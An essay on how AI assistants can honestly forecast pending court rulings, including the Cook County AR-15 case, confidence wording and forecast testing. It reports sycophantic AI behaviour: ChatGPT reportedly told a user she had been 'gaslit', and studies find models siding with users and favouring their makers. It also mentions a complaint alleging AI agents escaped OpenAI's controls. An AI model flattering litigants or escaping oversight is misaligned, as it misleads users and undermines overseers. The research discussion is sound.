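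Laypeople are willing to act on a chatbot's legal advice. *Objection Overruled!* (Eike Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 288 people read advice written by either a lawyer or ChatGPT. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice, while those who knew it were about equally willing to act on either. In the last experiment, people could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 where guessing would score 0.5.

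The researchers measured what people said they would do, and real clients with money at stake might be more careful. The advice also did not concern pending cases. Still, a user who can barely distinguish a chatbot from a lawyer will not discount a confident sentence just because a chatbot wrote it. The assistant has to express its doubt in the sentence itself, because a standard disclaimer at the bottom does not identify which claim is weak.

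### A number or a word?

The strongest objection to stating confidence as a number is that it looks like a measurement. A user who reads "73%" may assume that someone has counted similar cases and can tell 73% from 71%, when the assistant may have combined one base rate with a few news reports. Users may also trust a computer's percentage more than a lawyer's "probably", even if the lawyer knows more. The evidence on length and fluency suggests that users will not correct for either problem on their own.

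A vague word still conveys an estimate. An assistant that writes "the government will probably lose" has predicted an outcome with an unstated level of confidence. The user has to guess that level, and nobody can later check whether it was right. If the government wins, the assistant's defender can say that "probably" never meant "certainly", however often such forecasts fail.

An assistant can best avoid false precision by giving a round number, because rounding adds little to the expected Brier score, a measure of forecast error. Stating p when the true chance is q adds (p − q)² to that score. If the true chance is 73% and the assistant says 70%, the score rises by 0.03², or 0.0009. If the assistant says "probably" and the user takes that to mean 55%, the expected score of the user's own forecast rises by 0.18², or 0.0324, which is 36 times as much.

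How far to round a probability depends on the forecaster's skill. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a tournament on world politics into broad categories like those intelligence agencies use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Nobody has shown that AI assistants forecast rulings with comparable skill, so it is sensible for them to round to multiples of 5 or 10 when the probability is between about 10% and 90%. Closer to 0% or 100%, small differences matter more. A defendant with a 1% chance of prison may reasonably choose a different plea from one with a 5% chance, so "under 10%" would be too coarse for them.

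Giving a range is another way to look less precise. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found in five experiments that putting a numerical range around a statistic lowered people's trust in it only slightly, while saying in words that the statistic was uncertain lowered trust more. The statistics were figures such as unemployment, which have a true value that a survey can miss. A range around the probability of a single ruling is harder to interpret. "Between 60% and 80%" could mean that two methods gave different results, or that the assistant expects its estimate to move within those limits. A litigant may also notice only the end they prefer.

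A range helps when the assistant can explain the two ends. For example, it could write, "I'd put the chance at about 65%. I'd say 55% if I relied only on the argument, and 70% if I relied only on the Court's record." Without an explanation, one rounded figure is clearer.

"About two in three" works well for many users because it sounds approximate but still gives a figure that someone can score. Like a percentage, it needs to be followed by a clearly stated event. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. An importer could similarly read "a 70% chance of a refund" as a promise of 70% of the money. "There's about a 70% chance that you get your money back, and a 30% chance that you get nothing" is longer, but harder to misread.

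An assistant doesn't need a probability or a hedge to state a fact it can confirm in the court docket. If it writes "the ban is probably still in force," it usually hasn't checked the docket.

### The order of the answer

Users act on the first clear statement they find, so the statement most likely to keep them out of trouble should come first.

1. The rule that applies to the user today, with the date of the check.
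2. The probability of the outcome the user cares about, with the event and deadline spelled out.
3. The basis for the number and the date of the evidence, in a sentence or two.
4. What would change the estimate.
5. What to do now, and under each possible result.

The current legal status is a fact and the expected ruling is an estimate, so they belong in separate sentences. A reader told that "the ban is in force but will probably fall" may remember only the second half. The basis for the estimate can be short, since it only needs to show whether the number comes from a court record, a market or the assistant's own reading. Including the estimate's date keeps the user from treating an old figure as current.

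Telling the user what to do under each possible ruling is often more useful than refining the estimate. In the tariff case, suing made sense for the kitchenware importer at almost any probability. If the user's best action is the same however the court rules, the assistant can state that action first and the probability after it.

### The Cook County rifle ban

A resident of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, asks on 5 December 2026: "Is the AR-15 ban about to go? Can I buy one now?"

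The assistant should start with the docket. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cutberto Viramontes, et al., Petitioners v. Cook County, Illinois, et al* (2025) gives the case number as 25-238. The federal appeals court for the region ruled on 2 June 2025, and on 30 June 2026 the justices agreed to review its decision. They joined the case with the challenge to Connecticut's ban and set both for argument on 2 December. On 29 October the challengers asked the Court to drop Viramontes from the case. By late November the docket listed the case under another challenger's name, Khaya, so searching by number is safer than by name.

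The docket also leads to the exact question before the Court. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026), the justices will decide whether the Constitution guarantees "the right to possess AR-15 platform and similar semiautomatic rifles". The county's ordinance is broader, and a press release from the Cook County State's Attorney's Office describes it as a ban on selling, possessing and transferring assault weapons and large-capacity magazines. A ruling for the challengers could therefore leave the magazine rules in dispute.

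Illinois has its own ban, which Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Seeks Supreme Court Review in Assault Weapons Ban Case* (2025) calls "nearly identical". The foundation is challenging both laws. A federal trial judge found the state ban unconstitutional, and an appeals court was due to hear the case in September 2025, according to The Center Square's *Plaintiffs take Cook County gun ban challenge to SCOTUS* (2025). The assistant should also check that case, because ending the county's ban would not help this resident if the state's still applied.

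The Cook County case could also end without a ruling. The Firearms Policy Coalition, another challenger, lists a "suggestion of mootness" dated 5 November among the filings. A case is moot when there is no longer a live dispute for the court to settle. Birle (2026), in *Supreme Court punts on effort to dismiss 'assault weapons' case*, reports that the justices chose to wait until after the argument to decide whether to dismiss one of the two cases. If they dismiss one, they could still answer the question in the other. So the chance that Cook County loses its own case differs slightly from the chance that the Court recognises a right to own these rifles, and the resident mostly cares about the right.

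News reports of the argument show how much word choice can matter. The headlines of ABC News' *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026) and Reason's *SCOTUS seems inclined to overturn AR-15 bans* (2026) present the challengers as likely to win. Readers of CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) or the Associated Press' *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second Amendment* (2026) could easily conclude that each side has an even chance of winning. Totenberg and Hopz (2026), in *In Supreme Court gun case arguments, no slam dunk for either side*, also avoid naming a favourite.

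These headlines can all be right, because "closely split" describes the expected margin and "likely to strike" describes the probability of a result. A court can be very likely to rule one way by a 5–4 vote. An assistant that summarized the reports as "experts are divided" would present a difference in wording as a disagreement about the odds.

Inquisitr's *Supreme Court appears divided over AR-15 bans* (2026) gives a more detailed account, but its newsroom used AI tools to summarise other outlets' reporting, so an assistant should confirm its details in the transcript. Four conservative justices appeared open to the challengers' argument, and three liberal justices appeared to favour the bans. The challengers therefore need only one of the remaining two, Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Barrett. Barrett suggested that governments could "regulate the heck out of" AR-15s without banning them,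 which the Associated Press took as a sign that she may vote against the bans. Roberts questioned the challengers' argument that the Constitution protects weapons in common use.

Suppose Barrett has a 60% chance of siding with the challengers and Roberts has 40%, and the other seven vote as they seemed to lean. If the two votes were independent, the challengers would win at least one of them 76% of the time:

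1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76

If Roberts would join the challengers only when Barrett did, the figure would be 60%. The two justices heard the same arguments, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between. Over the long run, the Court has overturned 71% of the decisions it reviews, which is in the same region. "About two in three" is a fair summary that leaves a little room for a dismissal, or for a ruling that sends the cases back without settling the question. The inputs are judgments, and a reliable market price would be a reason to revise them.

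An overconfident assistant might tell the resident, "Yes, the ban is finished. The Supreme Court is about to strike it down, so you can go ahead and buy one." The resident could commit a crime by following this advice, even if the Court later strikes down the ban.

An evasive assistant might answer, "This is a complex and evolving area of law, and the outcome remains uncertain. Please consult a qualified attorney." The resident would not learn that the ban applies today, which is the fact they most need and the easiest to find.

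A good answer, assuming that the assistant has checked both dockets and found no order blocking either ban, could be:

> No. As of 5 December 2026, Cook County bans buying and owning AR-15s, and Illinois has a nearly identical statewide ban. The Supreme Court heard a case on these bans on 2 December and should rule by early July 2027. From press reports of the argument, I estimate about a two in three chance that it recognises a right to own these rifles. Four of the nine justices seemed to side with the gun owners, who need one more vote, and the Court overturns about 70% of the decisions it reviews. An order dismissing the case would change my estimate, but there may be little news before the ruling. I'd hold off on buying one or bringing one into the county for now. If the Court rules for the gun owners, you'd still need to confirm that neither the county's ban nor the state's applies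 to you before buying. Rules on large-capacity magazines may remain either way.

The answer gives no odds for when the resident can legally buy a rifle, because that also depends on what happens after the ruling. A ruling for the challengers would put similar laws in roughly a dozen states "in jeopardy", according to *Supreme Court on AR-15 and Magazine Bans*, but lower courts would still have to apply the ruling to each law. The Supreme Court also normally waits about a month after an opinion before sending its judgment to the lower court. If the resident asks whether they will be able to buy an AR-15 by July 2027, the assistant should give a figure well below two in three.

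The assistant should end its answer differently for different users, even when the facts are the same. A gun shop owner in the county might want to know whether to order stock, so the assistant should add that Inquisitr mentions a possible ruling that would forbid outright bans but allow strict regulation. If a resident already has such a rifle at home, the assistant should suggest talking to a lawyer before it offers a forecast, because the resident faces legal risk today regardless of how the Court rules.

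## When the user, the maker or the law has a stake in the answer

It is harder to forecast a ruling honestly when someone involved wants a particular answer. A user suing a landlord wants to hear that the case is strong, and an assistant's maker may be the defendant in a case the user asks about. Some laws also restrict who may predict the outcome of a case, or what information they may use.

### When the user wants to win

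In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against an insurer. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) gives the insurer's account of what happened next. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had, so she fired her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 court filings, which included an invented citation. The insurer is now suing OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. These are one side's allegations, but they show how an assistant can make a weak case feel strong.

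One cause is that the user supplies the facts. Suppose half the people with a certain kind of dispute would win in court. If 90% of them can tell a convincing story, and so can 60% of those who would lose, then hearing a convincing story raises the chance of winning to

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.60) = 0.60

or 60%. An assistant that treats every detail of the story as proven might say 85%.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models question a client's story. Legal experts turned each of 461 Chinese and US court opinions into two accounts, one of what the client believed and one of what the court found. A simulated client who knew only the first account talked to a model for up to ten turns, and the model then wrote a legal memo. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, covered 84% of the facts but handled only 58% of them correctly, judged against the court's findings.

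In a dispute over a bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a memo that covered 95% of the facts. But it handled only 10% of the facts correctly, because it adopted the client's theory of unpaid wages before checking whether the client had any right to the bonus. Checking the memo against the conversation would not have caught this mistake, because the conversation supported every claim in the memo. Some of the low scores may reflect weak legal skill rather than a tendency to please the client. The models did worst with clients who deferred to them or said little. Clients who challenged the model got results much closer to those of cooperative clients.

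The other cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) gave two models both sides of 60 disputes, over matters such as inheritance and child custody, and changed only the order of the stories and which one the user claimed as "my side". On average, the "my side" label multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would side with a story by about 11,000. That figure comes from token probabilities, so a stated forecast might move much less. The second model, a small Qwen model, favoured the user in all 60 disputes.

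Neither model is recent, but the problem persists. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave newer models each side of 1,000 personal conflicts in separate conversations and counted how often a model cleared both people of blame. ChatGPT did so 24 percentage points more often in its consumer app than through the interface that developers use. DeepSeek did so less often in its app (43% of conflicts) than through the developer interface (82%). A developer that wants to know how its app treats litigants therefore has to test the app itself.

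Users can also supply bad law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to follow misleading legal authority in a prompt. If a user pastes in a draft brief, the assistant should look up the cited cases before relying on them.

### Asking as the other side

Telling a model not to flatter the user does not reliably prevent sycophancy. When Christian and Mazor tried it, the Qwen model hardly changed, while GPT-4.1 overcorrected, becoming biased against the user. Having the model consider what it would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite works better. When Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested this on six models in *SWAY*, sycophancy fell almost to zero.

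For a pending case, an assistant can apply the same idea in four steps:

1. Rewrite the user's account in neutral words, calling the parties A and B and marking which facts are only allegations.
2. In a new conversation, ask as A for the chance that A wins.
3. In another new conversation, ask as B for the chance that B wins.
4. Compare the answers.

If u is the chance given to the user's side and v the chance given to the opponent, and one of them must win, a fair estimate for the user is

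(u + 1 − v) ÷ 2

Suppose the assistant tells A that A has a 75% chance of winning, and tells B that B has a 60% chance. The two chances add up to 135% instead of 100%. B's 60% implies a 40% chance for A, so the corrected estimate for A is the average of the two, (0.75 + 0.40) ÷ 2, or about 58%.

The new conversations matter because models are bad at ignoring information they have already seen. In a related test on race and gender, Christian and Mazor told models that had seen a scenario to answer from a redacted version of it. This instruction moved their answers further from those of a model that had never seen the details. When the researchers instead showed each model the verdict of a copy that had not been told which party was the user, the models mostly accepted it, though less often when it went against the user. A developer could remove this remaining favouritism by using the copy's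 answer directly.

Swapping sides cannot supply facts the user left out, since both copies work from the same account. The assistant should ask what the other side says, and whether the user has signed anything or received a ruling. If an important fact is still in dispute, it can give two forecasts: "If the judge believes your account of the phone call, I'd put your chance at 75%. If not, it's about 20%." If the judge is equally likely to believe the account or not, the overall chance is 47.5%, but the two figures are more useful because they show the user which evidence to look for. In Dela Torre's case, the question to ask was whether a court had any ground for setting aside the release.

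### Politically divisive cases

A user can have a strong stake in a case without being a party to it. If an assistant says there is about a two in three chance that the Supreme Court recognises a right to own AR-15s, it is predicting how nine justices will vote, not judging who is right. But a gun owner may take the forecast as support for their view, and a gun-control campaigner may take it as opposition to theirs.

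The probability an assistant gives should not change with the user's politics. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models agreed more with contested claims after reading arguments for them, and less after reading arguments against them. The study measured opinions rather than forecasts, but a message with arguments about "weapons of war" or "our God-given rights" could plausibly shift a forecast in the same way. An assistant can check for this by removing the loaded words and asking itself the question again.

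The wording of a forecast can also imply an endorsement. "The Court will probably restore gun owners' rights" and "the Court will probably put more guns on the streets" predict the same ruling, but each takes a side. A neutral version is "the Court will probably hold that the Constitution protects owning these rifles." Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political questions, much as a professional dealing with the public would hold back. It can still give a forecast, which people on both sides need in order to plan. If the user then asks, "So you think the ban is wrong?", the assistant can answer that it was predicting the ruling and offer the best argument on each side.

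### When the maker is a defendant

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a state court order under California's law against unfair business practices. The groups want to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Several of the same companies are defendants in copyright cases. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) describes one in which the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers accuse six AI companies of training models on pirated books.

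A user who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about these cases is using a product made by a defendant. Switching to another assistant may not help, since the November suit names the makers of most of the leading American assistants. The makers of Chinese models are outside the suit, but they would gain if a court stopped their American rivals.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that limit how far their models may favour the company. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude consider harm that its own conduct could do to Anthropic, but otherwise gives the company's interests no special weight when Claude informs or advises people. OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. This rule is less directly relevant, because a model could slant a legal forecast in the company's favour without trying to sell anything.

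Written rules don't show how a model behaves, and there appears to be no published test of whether assistants favour their makers when forecasting lawsuits. The nearest evidence is *DarkBench* (Esben Kran and colleagues, 2025), which asked chatbots to compare AI models and found that some favoured their own developer's models. To guard against this kind of bias, Zhang and colleagues, who used three models to grade the legal memos, excluded each one from grading models made by its own company.

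An assistant's forecast that its maker will win does not by itself prove bias. The November plaintiffs want to stop AI development, while an antitrust suit from September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow it down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). An assistant that favoured its maker would predict that both suits will fail, but an impartial lawyer might predict the same.

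A proper test would compare assistants across many cases:

favouritism = (assistant's estimate − other assistants' estimate, when its maker is the defendant) − (the same difference, when another company is)

Suppose an assistant gives its own maker a 65% chance of winning on average, while other assistants give that maker 55%. In suits against other companies, it gives the defendant 52% and the other assistants give 50%. Its favouritism is 10 − 2, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting the second difference corrects for any general tendency to favour defendants. A negative result would also be a fault. A model trained hard to look independent might become biased against its maker, just as GPT-4.1 was biased against its users.

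Until somebody runs such a test, an assistant should disclose the conflict in its first sentence or two: "I'm made by one of the companies being sued, so check this against other sources." But disclosure is not enough. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers with a conflict of interest help people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose the conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

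The assistant should therefore rely on evidence that the user can check, such as the docket, the judge's orders and forecasts by people with no role in the case. It should treat both sides' claims as unproven. The November complaint opens by alleging that AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls in July and hacked another company. OpenAI's own report of such an incident at the company Hugging Face is better evidence than the complaint because the admission goes against OpenAI's interest. The court has not ruled on whether such incidents make AI development an unfair business practice. If the assistant finds no independent forecast, it can say so and give a wide range, with the reason for each end.

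### France's ban on profiling judges

In France, an assistant may break the law if it forecasts a ruling from the judge's past decisions, which are some of the best evidence for a forecast. A law of 23 March 2019 opened more court decisions to the public but forbade anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

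Supporters of the ban fear that published profiles would put pressure on judges and help litigants choose a court by its judges. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, accepted both concerns when it upheld the ban. Profiles can also mislead. French judicial panels issue a single decision without published dissents, so a judge's name on a ruling doesn't show how that judge voted. A judge may also look harsh only because they handle the hardest cases.

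Opponents of the ban answer that judges differ whether or not anyone measures the differences. Local lawyers learn a judge's habits from experience, so the ban mainly keeps this knowledge from people who can't afford those lawyers. It also makes a biased judge harder for journalists and researchers to detect. Requiring a minimum number of comparable cases would deal with misleading statistics without banning good ones, but it would not relieve the pressure on judges.

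Stiglitz notes that at least one American court, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., instead began announcing earlier which judges would hear a case. One of its judges said the court was happy if this led parties to settle to avoid a particular panel.

An assistant can usefully look up the judge in an American case, but it should not build a profile of a judge for a user in France, which bans such profiles. It can still use figures for a whole court, such as the share of children placed with their fathers in Caen, because they don't depend on a judge's identity. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a foreign company that answers a user in France.

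### When a forecast becomes legal advice

American states allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, but their definitions of practice vary. Many separate general information from advice that applies the law to one person's facts. Telling someone that the Supreme Court overturns about 70% of the decisions it reviews is information, while telling them they have a 30% chance of winning their appeal looks more like advice. Most litigants want to know their own chances.

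The Illinois case may clarify where AI companies stand, but perhaps less than people hope. The state has one law against unlicensed individuals practising law and another, from 1917, against corporations providing legal services. The insurer sued under the first, although Kalish considers the second the obvious fit. If OpenAI wins because the first law doesn't cover it, the court won't have decided whether the second does. The suit is also about briefs that ChatGPT wrote, so even a win for the insurer might not settle whether forecasts count as legal practice.

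OpenAI argues that ChatGPT "advances access to justice" and that it cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Kalish thinks these claims conflict, but a tool can be useful without intending anything. If the first claim is true, though, wrong answers matter more. Two studies Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. If the law stopped assistants from discussing individual cases, many of these people would get no advice. If it set no limits, some would file hopeless claims and might have to pay for them.

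OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using its services for tailored legal advice without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires businesses that give consumers legal guidance through Claude to have a qualified professional review it and to disclose that they use AI. Both policies mainly govern what customers may do with a model, not how the model should answer a tenant who asks about an eviction hearing.

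State legislatures have also started to write rules for AI. Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025, lists personalised legal advice among "high-risk" interactions and regulates them through disclosure requirements. Illinois went further with therapy that year and barred AI systems from providing it. A company that offers legal forecasts therefore has to check the law in each state where it has users.

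An assistant can reduce the risk to the user under any of these rules. It should never imply that it is a lawyer. It can give the base rate, explain which facts would make the user's chances better or worse than that, and name any deadline. If the user may lose a home or go to prison, it should say where to find legal aid before it discusses the odds. A disclaimer alone would not have helped Dela Torre. She already had a lawyer's advice and, according to the insurer, dropped it because ChatGPT agreed with her.

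### Whether forecasts change the outcome

Parties tend to go to trial when each side overrates its chances, so a forecast that both sides trust should lead to more settlements. In the earlier example of a $100,000 claim with trial costs of $15,000 a side, the parties could not settle because the plaintiff put its chance of winning at 70% and the defendant put it at 30%. Suppose a neutral forecast puts it at 50%, and each side moves halfway towards that figure. The plaintiff, now at 60%, will accept anything above $45,000, and the defendant, now at 40%, will pay up to $55,000, so they can settle.

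In a field experiment in Mexico's largest labour court, researchers asked both sides for their chances of winning, and the answers added up to almost 150%, according to VoxDev. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, gave parties personalised predictions of how their cases would end. Settlement rates doubled, but only if the worker was there to receive the prediction, probably in part because some workers' lawyers did not pass it on. An assistant speaks to the litigant directly, so its forecasts could be more effective than those sent through a lawyer.

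According to Stiglitz, a 2025 experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett found that forecasts of legal outcomes brought the two sides' expectations closer together. The resulting settlements may still be unfair. If the neutral forecast in the $100,000 claim had mistakenly been 40%, the parties could still have settled, but the range would have fallen to between $40,000 and $50,000. The plaintiff would probably have lost about $5,000 to the error without knowing it.

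Sycophantic forecasts would make settlement less likely. If each side's assistant predicts that its own user will probably win, both sides become more confident and their expectations move further apart. Asking the question from the other side's position therefore helps the opponent and the court as well as the user.

There is much less evidence on whether forecasts change rulings. Niblett (2025), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, calls the effect of judges' own use of AI on civil outcomes "underexplored". Forecasts can also affect the law indirectly, by changing which cases reach a judge.

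Stiglitz worries that people who rely too heavily on forecasts will stop bringing cases that could change the law. Predictive models learn from past decisions, so they tend to predict that courts will rule as they have before. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools, even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that most justices would overrule the precedent that allowed segregation. Stiglitz thinks a model would probably have forecast a loss. Marshall's side went ahead anyway, so Stiglitz expects forecasts to slow legal change rather than stop it. Most of the harm would come from ordinary cases that settle before a judge can adjust a rule or explain it in a published opinion.

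An assistant can state a low probability without presenting it as a reason to give up. Settling early is often the right choice for the person asking. A tenant who only wants a $2,000 deposit back, for example, should probably not spend $5,000 on a 10% chance of winning. But a civil rights group with the same chance may reasonably go to court, because a win would protect thousands of other people. The assistant should give both the same number and ask what a win would be worth to them.

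## Testing whether stated confidence was right

An assistant's conversations can't show whether its stated confidence was right, because few users come back to say how their case ended. Someone has to run a test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe the gold standard: ask about events that are still open, wait for them to resolve, and score the forecasts. For pending rulings, the steps are:

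1. Choose the cases by a rule, before the courts decide them. The rule could be every case argued in a term or every fiftieth lawsuit filed in a district. A tester who picks cases by hand may favour the easy ones.
2. Write the resolution criteria for each case, including what counts if the parties settle or the court dismisses the case.
3. Fix the model version, the prompt, and the documents or search tools the model may use.
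4. Ask for a probability and for the reply a user would see, and save both.
5. Publish the forecasts before the rulings. A tester who wants to keep them private for now can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that stops matching if anyone edits it.
6. Score every forecast when the case ends or the deadline passes.

Testers should ask about each case several times. A single run per product, as in the National Law Review's *Chatrie* test, can mislead because some models' answers vary widely between runs. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested models' forecasts of whether cancer drug trials would finish. Most models' forecasts moved by about two percentage points between runs, but DeepSeek's jumped between 0% and 100% for about a fifth of the trials.

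Refusals need a score too, or an assistant could improve its record by answering only when the case is easy. One option is to give a refusal a Brier score of 0.25, as if the assistant had said 50%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes using this score for missing forecasts when training forecasting models. A forecaster who states the true chance never has an expected score worse than 0.25, so refusing cannot improve it.

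Leaving out cases that settle changes what a test measures. In the lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied, plaintiffs won 22%, lost 44% and settled 34%. Among the cases that did not settle, plaintiffs won 33%. An assistant that learned only from those cases would overstate a new plaintiff's chance of a court victory by 11 points. Supreme Court tests have a similar but smaller gap. Stiglitz left out cases that the justices dismissed after agreeing to hear them, so the model's 82% does not measure how well it would have handled a dismissal.

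### What counted as "yes" in *Bost*

In October 2025, Good Judgment Open (2025) asked its forecasters whether the Supreme Court would rule that the plaintiffs in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* had standing, the right to bring the lawsuit. The plaintiffs, a group of voters and candidates, had sued Illinois for counting ballots that arrive after election day. Two lower courts had held that they lacked standing.

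The criteria settled in advance how to resolve outcomes that could have been disputed. The answer would be "No" if the Court decided the case without addressing standing, or did not decide it that term. The answer would be "Yes" if the Court found that any one of the challengers had standing, so a ruling that the candidates had standing but the voters did not would still count. The question closed "Yes" on 14 January 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 60%, which gave a Brier score of 0.16.

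Under these rules, "No" covered a loss on standing, a ruling on something else, and no ruling at all. Suppose an assistant saw a 90% chance that the Court would address standing that term and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would find standing. The forecast for "Yes" would be 0.9 × 0.67, or 60%. The other 40% would combine a 30% chance that the challengers lose on standing with a 10% chance that the question stays open. If the assistant told an Illinois candidate "there's a 40% chance the Court says you can't sue," it would be misreading its own forecast by counting an open question as a loss.

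The site could instead have cancelled the question if the Court did not address standing. That rule would also be fair, but it would require a different forecast (67% in this example), so a tester who chooses between the two rules after the Court decides can change the score. Neither version covers whether Illinois may count the late ballots, which a decision on standing does not settle.

### How outcomes leak into backtests

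A live test can take years, so most researchers run backtests, in which they ask a model about cases that have already ended and try to hide the outcome from it. The outcome can still leak in several ways.

Researchers can rarely get the documents that the parties filed before a ruling, so they often summarise the judgment instead. The judge wrote it knowing who had won, so its wording can reveal the outcome. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. One of their models predicted outcomes from 5,000 three-word phrases. With help from a language model, they marked 200 of these phrases, such as "claimant failed to", as giveaways. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to wins, losses and other results.

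| What the forecaster used | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 56.1 |
| Everything except the giveaways, after retraining | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students reading the same summaries | About 51 |

A model given only the giveaway phrases beat the students. Because removing those phrases lowered performance by less than one point, Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments still contain useful evidence. The drop could also be small because the list of giveaways missed subtler clues. When two legal reviewers checked a sample of 30 phrases, one agreed with the language model's labels 67% of the time and the other 53%.

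A model may have read about the ruling during training. The usual check compares its scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did better on the questions that resolved earlier, probably because a model legitimately knows more about the period just after its cutoff than about later months.

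Even a vague memory of the outcome can inflate a score. Zhang and Stadie describe leakage as a pull towards the truth:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

A leak of strength w, from 0 to 1, moves the forecast that fraction of the way toward the actual outcome, so the squared error shrinks to (1 − w)² of what it would have been without the leak. If a model would have given reversal a 40% chance without the leak, and the court reversed, its squared error would have been 0.36. A leak of half strength moves the forecast to 70% and cuts the error to 0.09, a quarter of what it was.

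Researchers confirmed that a model's forecasting scores are inflated by leakage, meaning that its training text reveals the outcomes it is asked to predict. They trained two copies of one model on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated how certain events had turned out. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. They suggest measuring leakage in a finished model by comparing it with a similar model that could not have seen the outcomes. Using archived live forecasts from earlier OpenAI models for this comparison, they found a sign of leakage in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff but no significant leakage in five other models.

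Published training cutoffs are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt suggested a later cutoff, the model correctly dated a November 2023 summit, though this may have been a guess. They recommend testing with cases decided after the model's release, or at least a few months after its cutoff.

Changing the names in a case is a partial check for memorisation. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that replacing real case names with invented ones lowered a GPT-6 model's accuracy only from 73.8% to 73.3% on a multiple-choice test about the holdings of cited cases. This suggests that memorisation is a small concern for obscure cases, but a model would still recognise a well-known dispute, such as one over birthright citizenship, from its subject.

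Researchers often let a model search the web with a filter that should hide anything published after a chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer directly. Some websites had updated old pages or displayed the wrong date, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article. Missing information could also be a clue, as when an up-to-date timeline of a conflict mentioned no war.

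The model's Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, no better than without any search, and 0.11 with pages that strongly leaked the answer. El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 questions because a page revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

Leaked information also seems to help less in forecasting court rulings. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tested a model on 100 Supreme Court cases, with and without a system that removed leaked claims from its reasoning. Removing the leaks worsened the model's Brier score from 0.165 to 0.182. Leaks helped far more in predicting basketball salaries and share prices, and the researchers suggest this is because precedents and statutes already contain much of the information needed to forecast a ruling.

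A difference of 0.017 is still large compared with the skill such tests are meant to measure. If the Court had overturned 71% of these judgments, its long-run average, a forecast of 71% for every case would have scored 0.206. The clean forecasts beat that score by 0.024 and the leaky ones by 0.041, so the leaks would have made the model look about 70% more skilful. With only 100 cases, chance could also explain much of the gap.

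Some older models, including the Katz model, used the date of the ruling, which nobody knows in advance, as an input. Without such facts, that model got about one fewer case right in Stiglitz's test. An assistant may fairly use the time that has already passed. In June, it can take into account that the justices have not decided a case they heard in October, but not how much longer they will take.

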